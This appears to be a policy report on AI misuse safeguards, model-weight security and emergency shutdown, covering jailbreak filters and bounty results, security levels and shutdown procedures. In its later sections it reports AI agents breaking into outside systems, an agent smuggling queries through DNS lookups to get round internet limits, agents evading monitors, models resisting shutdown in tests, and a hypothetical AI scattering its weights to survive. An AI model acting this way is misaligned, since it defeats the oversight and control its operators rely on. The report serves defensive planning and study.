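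Sharma and colleagues tested the first version by inviting 405 people to try to break it, and about 183 actively took part. The testers had to get answers to ten dangerous questions with a single jailbreak and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions.

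Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to suggest what this means for a real attack. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, as the best tester did, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent, which is optimistic for the defender because a trick that works on one question often works on the next.

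This version was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The chemical weapons version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and increased the computation needed for the chatbot's answers by 23.7%.

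A public challenge then showed that a universal jailbreak was difficult but possible. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. The filters therefore make an attack slower and harder, which should stop most novices but may not stop a skilled and patient group.

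Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the protection use less compute and be harder to bypass. They replaced the separate filters with one that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. They then added a first check that uses little compute, so that the larger filter examines only suspicious conversations.

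In the latest design, that first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal calculations as it writes. The probe flags the text only if the sum stays high over several word fragments in a row. It adds almost no computing because the chatbot has already done the calculations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the filter at 45%. The two work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

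| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here means a jailbreak that gets the chatbot to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. Sharma and colleagues found that their design added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot. If the older design added as much, the newest would add less than 1%.

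The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. Testers found only one serious flaw in the newest design in about 198,000 attempts, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if it were no better than the oldest design. The refusal rate has also fallen less than it seems to have. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own like-for-like comparison the older design refused 0.073%. They also report that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

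Other developers are working on similar safeguards. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a probe backed by a language model performed almost as well as the language model alone and cost little more to run than the probe by itself. One disadvantage of probes as a platform is that each reads the internal calculations of a particular chatbot, so developers have to train a new probe for each model, although they can reuse the training examples.

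### Repairing a filter after a new attack

A filter can lose effectiveness as attackers learn to get around it, much as a vaccine does when a virus mutates. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to repair the filter quickly. When monitoring finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes about a thousand variations of it, and the developer retrains the filter on them.

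Peng and colleagues tested the idea on three language models and six types of attack. Retraining the filter on one example of each type cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. They set the filter's threshold so that it refused no more harmless requests than before. However, they assumed that someone would detect each new jailbreak after it succeeded, and detection is often the hardest part.

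By May 2025 Anthropic had adopted the approach. It split about 16,000 prompts from its previous tests by date and retrained a filter on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days.

Anthropic says it can often complete this kind of repair in 1 to 10 days, while fixing a deeper weakness might take weeks or months of new research. Training and testing take less than three hours of a routine repair, so faster training would hardly shorten the response time, which depends mostly on detection and deployment. To find jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic runs slower, more accurate filters over past conversations, pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires companies to watch public forums and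 black markets.

Even with these measures, Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak might be publicly available on as many as one day in five. It considers this tolerable because it thinks a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would keep losing access as the company repaired the filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses similar reasoning to decide how fast a developer must react. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, but might be fast enough if the attack took months to prepare. The paper also recommends that developers practise their response before release.

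The assumption about time is the weak point. Someone might get a usable plan in one long session and carry it out without further help from the AI, and Anthropic admits it is not confident about how likely this is. An attacker could also use a jailbreak for longer by keeping it secret, though Anthropic thinks its testers would usually find the same weakness first.

Repairs can also inconvenience legitimate users. After the retraining in Anthropic's test, wrongful refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If each repair had a similar effect, the filter would soon be useless to biologists. Anthropic believes training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would prevent this.

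### Switching on protection before it is clearly needed

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it must have the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include misuse filters and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

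Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was below the threshold but did better than earlier models on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed that it needed protection. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that this let it develop and refine the protections before they were needed.

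Much of the work was done before Opus 4 launched. The filters had been through their first bounty programme in 2024, and Anthropic had run another on Sonnet 3.7. It had also chosen a repair method and written a procedure for vetting users who needed an exemption. Anthropic activated the protections about three months after releasing Sonnet 3.7, but 20 months after the policy first called for them. A company starting from nothing in February 2025 would probably not have been ready by May.

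Anthropic limited the first filters to biological weapons to keep the burden on users small. It acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate requests, but expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The burden is uneven, since most people never ask about viruses while a virologist may do so all day. Vetted organisations can apply for an exemption, which helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers.

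OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first time the company had treated a model this way.

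The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, as Fortune (2025) reported. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that SecureBio tested the system externally and that OpenAI has run a bounty programme for biological risks. OpenAI's filters work in two stages, with a fast check for whether a conversation concerns biology and a more compute-intensive check for those that do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it also treated the model's reasoning version as "High", so much of the preparation for the first launch could serve the second.

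Activating a filter early is a much smaller risk than building a vaccine factory early. A developer can switch off an unnecessary filter at once, and Anthropic reserved the right to do so if Opus 4 was below the threshold. The developer cannot recover the money spent on training and testing, but the same tools will be useful for the next model. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies had since built similar filters. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, but OpenAI's decision to keep its safeguards for GPT-5 is consistent with that conclusion.

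The same review found that thresholds were less useful as warnings than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but this does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies with volunteers could give a better answer, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A company can respond by acting early, as Anthropic did, but uncertain evidence is a weak basis for asking competitors or governments to do the same.

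Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want governments to require frontier safety policies and treat them as part of emergency planning. They point to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to defining at least one level of danger that no current model has reached and estimating when their models will reach it. A regulator could count back from that date to check whether the safeguards would be ready. Companies that do not sign the code have to show in other ways that they comply with EU law.

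### Giving defenders a model first

Filters are less useful when attackers and defenders need the same information. A software company looks for flaws in its own products to fix them, but a hacker could use the same results to break in. With staged access, a developer gives the model to selected defenders first so they can fix the flaws they find before the model is released more widely. This gives defenders more warning without requiring a filter to infer each user's intentions.

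In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that companies controlling important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used this private access to find and patch vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. They think these companies may have needed only a few weeks' head start. In September, OpenAI also gave its GPT-6 Astra model to selected customers first.

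A fix protects users only once they install it. Suppose early access lasts eight weeks, a company needs two weeks to fix a flaw, and its customers take up to ten more to install the update. The company finishes six weeks before the model's general release, but its slowest customers remain exposed for four weeks after it. Small organisations with no security staff are likely to be among the slowest, and they are also unlikely to be chosen for early access.

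Staged access also depends on who is allowed to set the stages. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House reportedly held up a wider roll-out of Mythos, partly because computing power was scarce. In June it banned access to the model worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. If the government had agreed on tests and release conditions beforehand, it would have had less reason to improvise.

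The method suits software because a patch can be ready in days or weeks. In biology, early access might help researchers design vaccines, but a population has no equivalent of a software update. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that governments would need to start much earlier on measures such as watching for new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

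### The deadline set by public models

All these methods rely on the developer keeping control of the model. Some companies instead publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere, and users can remove the model's safety training. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. Once the weights are public, the developer also cannot repair a weakness or withdraw access.

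The best public models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is short. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the average gap at about three months, while Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight. Both estimates are for general ability, so the gap for a specific danger may be longer or shorter. The gap may also have changed since then.

If the gap holds, filters on a closed model that crosses a capability threshold give society three to eight months to build other defences before similar abilities are available without filters. That is enough time to patch major software, but Germany allows its reserve vaccine factories up to two years to get ready, and purchases for the US national stockpile follow budgets that take three years to prepare. Work on slower defences like these would have to begin long before any model crossed the threshold.

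Governments could gain time if developers told them as soon as an unreleased model showed a dangerous ability. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that, without an agreed procedure, executives may keep quiet for fear of an improvised ban. Governments would also lose time if developers were slow to recognise the danger. If a company took two months to decide that its model had crossed the threshold, a three-month gap would leave governments one month.

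Filters on closed models are still useful after that point because they keep the most capable systems out of reach of most would-be attackers, and each new generation brings a new period of protection. The largest public models also need expensive hardware, which excludes some people. However, cloud companies rent out that hardware, and smaller models keep improving.

The remaining option is to keep dangerous material out of a public model's training data, or to try to make the finished model forget it. Sharma and colleagues note that forgetting is often incomplete, and that filtering the data is less flexible than updating a list of rules. Developers would have to choose what to exclude before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, to prepare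 separate evaluations for public models, on the assumption that the built-in safeguards will fail.

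## Protecting AI model weights from theft

A filter cannot stop someone who has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers can retrain a filter in under an hour, but much of the protection against theft consists of buildings, chips, vetted staff and trusted suppliers. Like a vaccine factory, this protection takes years to put in place, and extra money does little to speed up the work once a model crosses a capability threshold.

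### The five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery and break-ins, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

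| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare an SL5 attack to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, working for years and spending up to $1 billion. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government. They want SL5 mainly for AI that can automate AI research, because rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such AI.

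Developers do not publish their security levels, so the best evidence is informal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were starting on SL4 and some were much lower. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections it activated in 2025 mainly to stop non-state attackers, which is roughly the SL3 standard. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. SL2 would leave those models exposed to criminal gangs and insiders.

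The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, considers SL5 beyond current best practice. According to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an equally bleak assessment of new American data centres.

### What takes longest to build

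Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of their standard to measures that developers have to start years in advance. They want any system with network access to the weights to be in a room that follows US construction rules for protecting secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and interlocking doors must stop anyone from following a colleague inside. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the walls also have to block radio waves. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which weakens the signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power.

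The chips would have to decrypt the weights only inside themselves and keep them hidden even from the computer that controls the chips. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so AI developers must ask for them years in advance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of this protection, but it depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers do not plan for attackers who can physically reach the hardware.

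Staff vetting is slow too. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five tiers, and only people in the highest could enter the protected rooms unescorted, always in pairs. Their employer would repeat their checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a hostile state. Government clearances go deeper, but Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, which also employs many technical staff who are not US citizens.

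Developers would also have to check their suppliers, those suppliers' subcontractors, and samples of the chips they buy, and screen outside data for hidden attacks on the model. Nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably against a skilled attacker. Like the early immune markers in the vaccine plan, it depends on research that no one can schedule.

Model weights are slower to steal than most secrets because the files are huge. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but would need about six months over a link with a hardware limit of 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind around the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief who defeats every other control still cannot get the files out quickly.

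The limit also prevents the developer from moving the weights quickly. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The limit does not protect the research behind a model. A useful training method may be only a few lines of code, and someone can pass on such insights in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

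Nevo, who led the RAND study, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with private partners. Even lower security levels can be a heavy burden for a small developer. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls being told that a company of 30 people might have to move its whole team onto security.

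### The Astra delays of August 2026

A model's abilities can outpace a company's security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused some work in its research clusters. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, on its newest models intended for release.

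A separate problem then arose with Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

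| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold, and many other tasks are waiting to move to more secure systems |
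| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes clear that the two-week pause followed the break-in, not the Critical finding. OpenAI has not said when the hold on the largest run began, but it lasted at least 10 days, from 18 to 28 August. It lasted 21 days if it began with the Critical announcement, and 39 if it began on 20 July.

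The episode shows that the warning time can be much shorter than the time needed to respond. OpenAI had a few days of test results before it reached its conclusion, and then needed weeks to move its work to safer systems. It could close the gap only by stopping some of the work, an option that a health agency facing a virus does not have.

The interval is a poor guide to how long it takes to build strong weight security. Most of the changes OpenAI described were to software and networks in its existing data centres, such as isolating risky programs from the internet and monitoring what models do. Shielded rooms or new chips would have taken far longer. OpenAI listed better protection and encryption of the weights among its new controls on 7 August, but did not say how long they took or what kind of attacker they would stop. It was also building on earlier work, having published its safety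 policy in December 2023 and been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February.

Even this quicker work was expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. The pause also delayed Astra's release by several weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in late September after another incident.

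### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A developer can wait a few weeks for missing safeguards, but a promise to wait years for SL5 is much harder to keep. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training of more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

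In its review of the policy, Anthropic argued that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Nevo describes a similar problem, in which a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

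Critics reply that the new policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close, which is when a promise to pause matters most. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". A year earlier, Painter, the policy director at METR, had argued that such a promise is useful even if a company never has to pause, because managers who know that weak security could halt their next model have a reason to hire security staff early. Without the promise, they can more easily treat security as a side issue.

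The original idea behind these policies already allowed for competition. As Painter describes it, a developer could continue if the risk from other companies' AI was already intolerable and stopping would make matters worse. The developer would then have to alert the authorities, call for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was immediate. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and added an exception like this, which would have addressed much of its own objection.

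The critics' argument is stronger for safeguards that a company can build in weeks or months. OpenAI, for example, held back its largest run in August and still began releasing its flagship model in September. Anthropic's argument is stronger for SL5, because a company that cannot reach that level alone could be unable to end its pause.

### Designing data centres for a later upgrade

Nevo proposes a middle course in which companies and governments develop the means to reach SL5 but don't use all of them yet. This is a real option, as described earlier. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

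If the dangerous ability doubles every four months, cutting the remaining work from two years to six months would let a developer start when the ability reached about 35% of the threshold, instead of less than 2%.

Preparing a new data centre would probably mean choosing a site with room for guarded zones, leaving space for shielding, and ordering chips with the right security features. The company would also need to start vetting staff, since a secure building is of little use without people cleared to run it.

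Builders also need a standard to work towards. Outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), included the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 in a July workshop programme. It has also drafted its own guidance, summarised in the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

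Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the extra cost of making a data centre ready for SL5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features cannot be added later. The Security Industry Association's *Securing Data Centers* (2025) gives an older rule of thumb that physical security makes up 1–1.5% of a data centre's construction cost. SL5 would cost more, because that figure covers ordinary sites and leaves out the special chips and much of the vetting.

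A company can more easily estimate how much it should be willing to pay to prepare a building in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the site will need SL5, and that adding it to an unprepared building would close the site for a year. If preparation avoided that closure, it would be worth up to about $100 million, or 1% of the site's value. The figure could be higher, since a late upgrade also means paying for reconstruction while expensive chips sit idle.

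However, an ordinary data centre may not be a good starting point. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a set of slides on designing secure sites, finds "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose building. The alternative design runs more like a factory, with fixed software, no network connection and very few people on site.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar proposal and claims that companies could build such SL5 sites now with proven technology. This conflicts less than it seems to with Nevo's view that SL5 is years away, because the sites would only run already-trained models. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim is untested.

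Nevo suggests that small pilot sites could run sensitive government work in normal times and take in a model if its developer found after training that it was dangerous. Regular use would keep the staff trained and the equipment working, so the sites would be ready to secure a model. But they could not protect a model during training, and moving it to a secure site would not help if someone had already copied the weights.

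## Emergency shutdown of AI models and data centres

Weight security also makes a model easier to switch off, because it keeps the copies in a few known places. An emergency shutdown stops a model that is causing harm, or halts training that may produce a dangerous one. Turning off a computer takes seconds, so most of the response time goes to deciding to do it and finding every machine that runs the model. Developers can prepare for both steps in advance.

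### The steps of a shutdown

The company needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to decide that an alarm is real and stop the model, and a written rule for when to do so. Without a rule, a manager who fears the blame for a false alarm may keep waiting for more evidence. OpenAI had such a rule by August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

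In an emergency that involves many companies, the decision falls to a government, and officials can rehearse it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response.

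The responders then revoke the model's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may hold keys to cloud services and could use them to start new copies of itself. The company therefore needs an up-to-date list of keys, though the list will miss any the agent has stolen. Keys that expire within hours leave responders fewer to revoke. Responders can also cut off their own access by mistake. In October 2021 a faulty command took Facebook's services offline for about six hours and disabled the internal tools its engineers needed for the repair.

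Finding every running job and copy is probably the hardest step. The developer needs a register that covers training clusters, research servers, backups and the machines of cloud companies that resell the model. Cloud company staff may have to stop the copies on their machines, so the contract should state how quickly they must act. Customers who run a model on their own hardware may be slow to respond or may refuse, and the register will not include stolen copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a program to restart it when the news suggests that restrictions are easing. Some models have acted against their own shutdown in tests, so the shutdown controls should be on systems the model cannot reach.

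Cutting the network links keeps a model from spreading while the search goes on. The data centre needs a map of every route to the outside, because a model could still spread through one that was missed. It also needs a separate link for the shutdown controls. Gruetzemacher argues that the switches that cut the links should fail safe, so that a broken or compromised switch leaves the system disconnected.

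Cutting the power is the surest way to stop a machine. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, so someone on site has to turn those off as well. A sudden shutdown also wipes the machines' working memory, including evidence of what the model was doing. Responders should save the logs first if they have time.

Finally, the services that relied on the model have to fail over, that is, switch to a substitute. A hospital that uses a model to prioritise scans needs a second model, or enough radiologists to do the work by hand, as soon as the first model stops. Even a short interruption can disrupt services for days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but hospitals postponed operations and some organisations took days to recover because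 staff had to repair machines by hand.

The substitute may also run out of capacity. Suppose three companies each serve 100 units of demand and could each serve 130. If one stops, the other two can absorb only 60 of its 100 units. The remaining 40 go unserved, and they may include hospitals unless someone has decided in advance that hospitals come first.

### Four scales of shutdown

| Scale | Who orders it | What must exist beforehand | Most likely failure |
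|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment | The team on duty | An automatic stop and a substitute service | The automatic stop does not work |
| One developer | The company's leaders or a government | A register of copies and contracts with cloud companies | A copy keeps running on someone else's machines |
| All large data centres in a country | The government | Legal powers, a list of sites and contacts at each | Unlisted sites carry on while essential services fail |
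| Several countries | Their governments together | An agreement and a way to check it | One country continues in secret |

Gruetzemacher separates accidents from hostile AI at every scale. In an accident, for example, a group of trading agents might react to each other too fast for people to follow. For accidents he proposes circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices plunge. Against an AI that resists control, he wants governments to escalate in deliberate steps and keep each step in place until they have removed the threat, because a surviving copy of the AI could start again if they reconnected the network too early.

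He also expects that a government would rarely need to close just two or three sites, because an incident that one data centre's staff cannot contain probably involves copies of the AI in many places. If he is right, a country that has prepared only to shut down single sites will have little to build on when an incident spreads further.

Companies and governments have already used shutdowns at the smaller scales. The White House temporarily banned Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has twice stopped parts of its own work.

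### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numbers. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the agent hid questions to an outside chatbot inside DNS lookups. It first sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more, four of which asked how to reach the wider internet.

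OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied, that was five times the half hour allowed. The delay came from slow decision-making and a faulty switch, both of which a drill could have tested. Training runs save their progress regularly, so a drill loses little work. A monthly drill that lost two hours of computing would use less than 0.3% of the year's computing time.

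OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover its less capable models, and when OpenAI later described restarting, it mentioned only training and internal use, so customers probably kept their access. The pause was still broader than the one in August, when smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A pause this broad also interrupts safety testing, which a developer could avoid by first preparing a secure environment for safety work, as OpenAI had begun to do in August.

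KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause in training to earlier incidents, but OpenAI's own report attributed it to the DNS gap.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. OpenAI abandoned training of the affected model.

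Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its shutdown systems. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

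Outsiders have less reason for confidence. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. Press accounts of the pause also rest on OpenAI's own statements, and a rival company would have had to trust OpenAI that the machines had stopped.

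### What a wider halt would need

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and argue that even people who do not want a halt now should want to be able to order one.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the capacities involved. Authorities may need to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) or post-training (further adjusting a model after its main training). Which restriction matters depends on how late they act, because a limit on new training does not stop a dangerous model that already exists.

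Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and grade how ready the technology for each one is. Most of the measures work through computer chips, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and only a few factories can make the best ones. They find that 15 measures face no technical hurdles, 12 need significant work, and 8 lack a working prototype or a complete definition. Those that face no technical hurdles include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and installing switches there that turn chips off. The grades are preliminary and leave out politics, which may be the larger obstacle. For example, a government needs legal power to enter a data centre before it can inspect it or install switches.

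Barnett and colleagues want chip tracking to start soon because delay makes it harder. They cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, a register that started two years late would have ten times as much untracked capacity to trace. A register started without that delay would include 90% of all capacity after two years, even if it covered only new sales and nobody ever found the older chips.

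An alternative is to stop making new chips. Modern chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they were idle. However, existing chips would keep working, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might still delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough, but that estimate depends heavily on how fast methods improve.

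### How rivals could check each other's stop

A country that halts while its rival continues in secret loses ground, so neither is likely to stop without a way to check the other. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, asked for tools to do this. Those available differ greatly in readiness:

| Tool | What it can show | Technical readiness in 2025, by Barnett and colleagues' grades |
|---|---|---|
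| Manufacturers' shipping records | Where chips went | High |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether the chips on site match the declared number | High |
| Outside measurements of a data centre, such as power use | Whether the site is working hard | High, as part of a wider group of data-centre controls |
| Monitoring software | Which tasks the chips are running | Low |
| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Low |

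Chip counts have to be very accurate. If the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors miss 2% of them, 200,000 chips go uncounted. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the missing chips could together perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply, would take about two weeks.

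Monitoring power and heat would help to find the chips. Each draws about 700 watts at full load, so 200,000 would need 140 megawatts before cooling. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which an infrared satellite could detect, and the grid operator would see the demand. If the owner spread the chips over 200 sites, each site would draw only 0.7 megawatts and look like an ordinary business. Training one model across so many sites would be slower and harder, though perhaps not impossible.

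It is hard to tell from a data centre's power use what its chips are computing. A data centre that answers hospitals' questions may use power much like one that trains a forbidden model. A complete stop is easier to verify than a partial one because any large power draw during a complete stop is suspicious. For this reason, OpenAI's September pause would have been hard to confirm from outside.

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with shipping records and install cameras or seals, as nuclear inspectors do. They can confirm that a declared site is idle during a visit, but they need repeat visits or permanent equipment to confirm that it stays idle. They also need someone to tell them about undeclared sites. Barnett and colleagues include whistleblowers and ordinary espionage among the measures that are technically ready.

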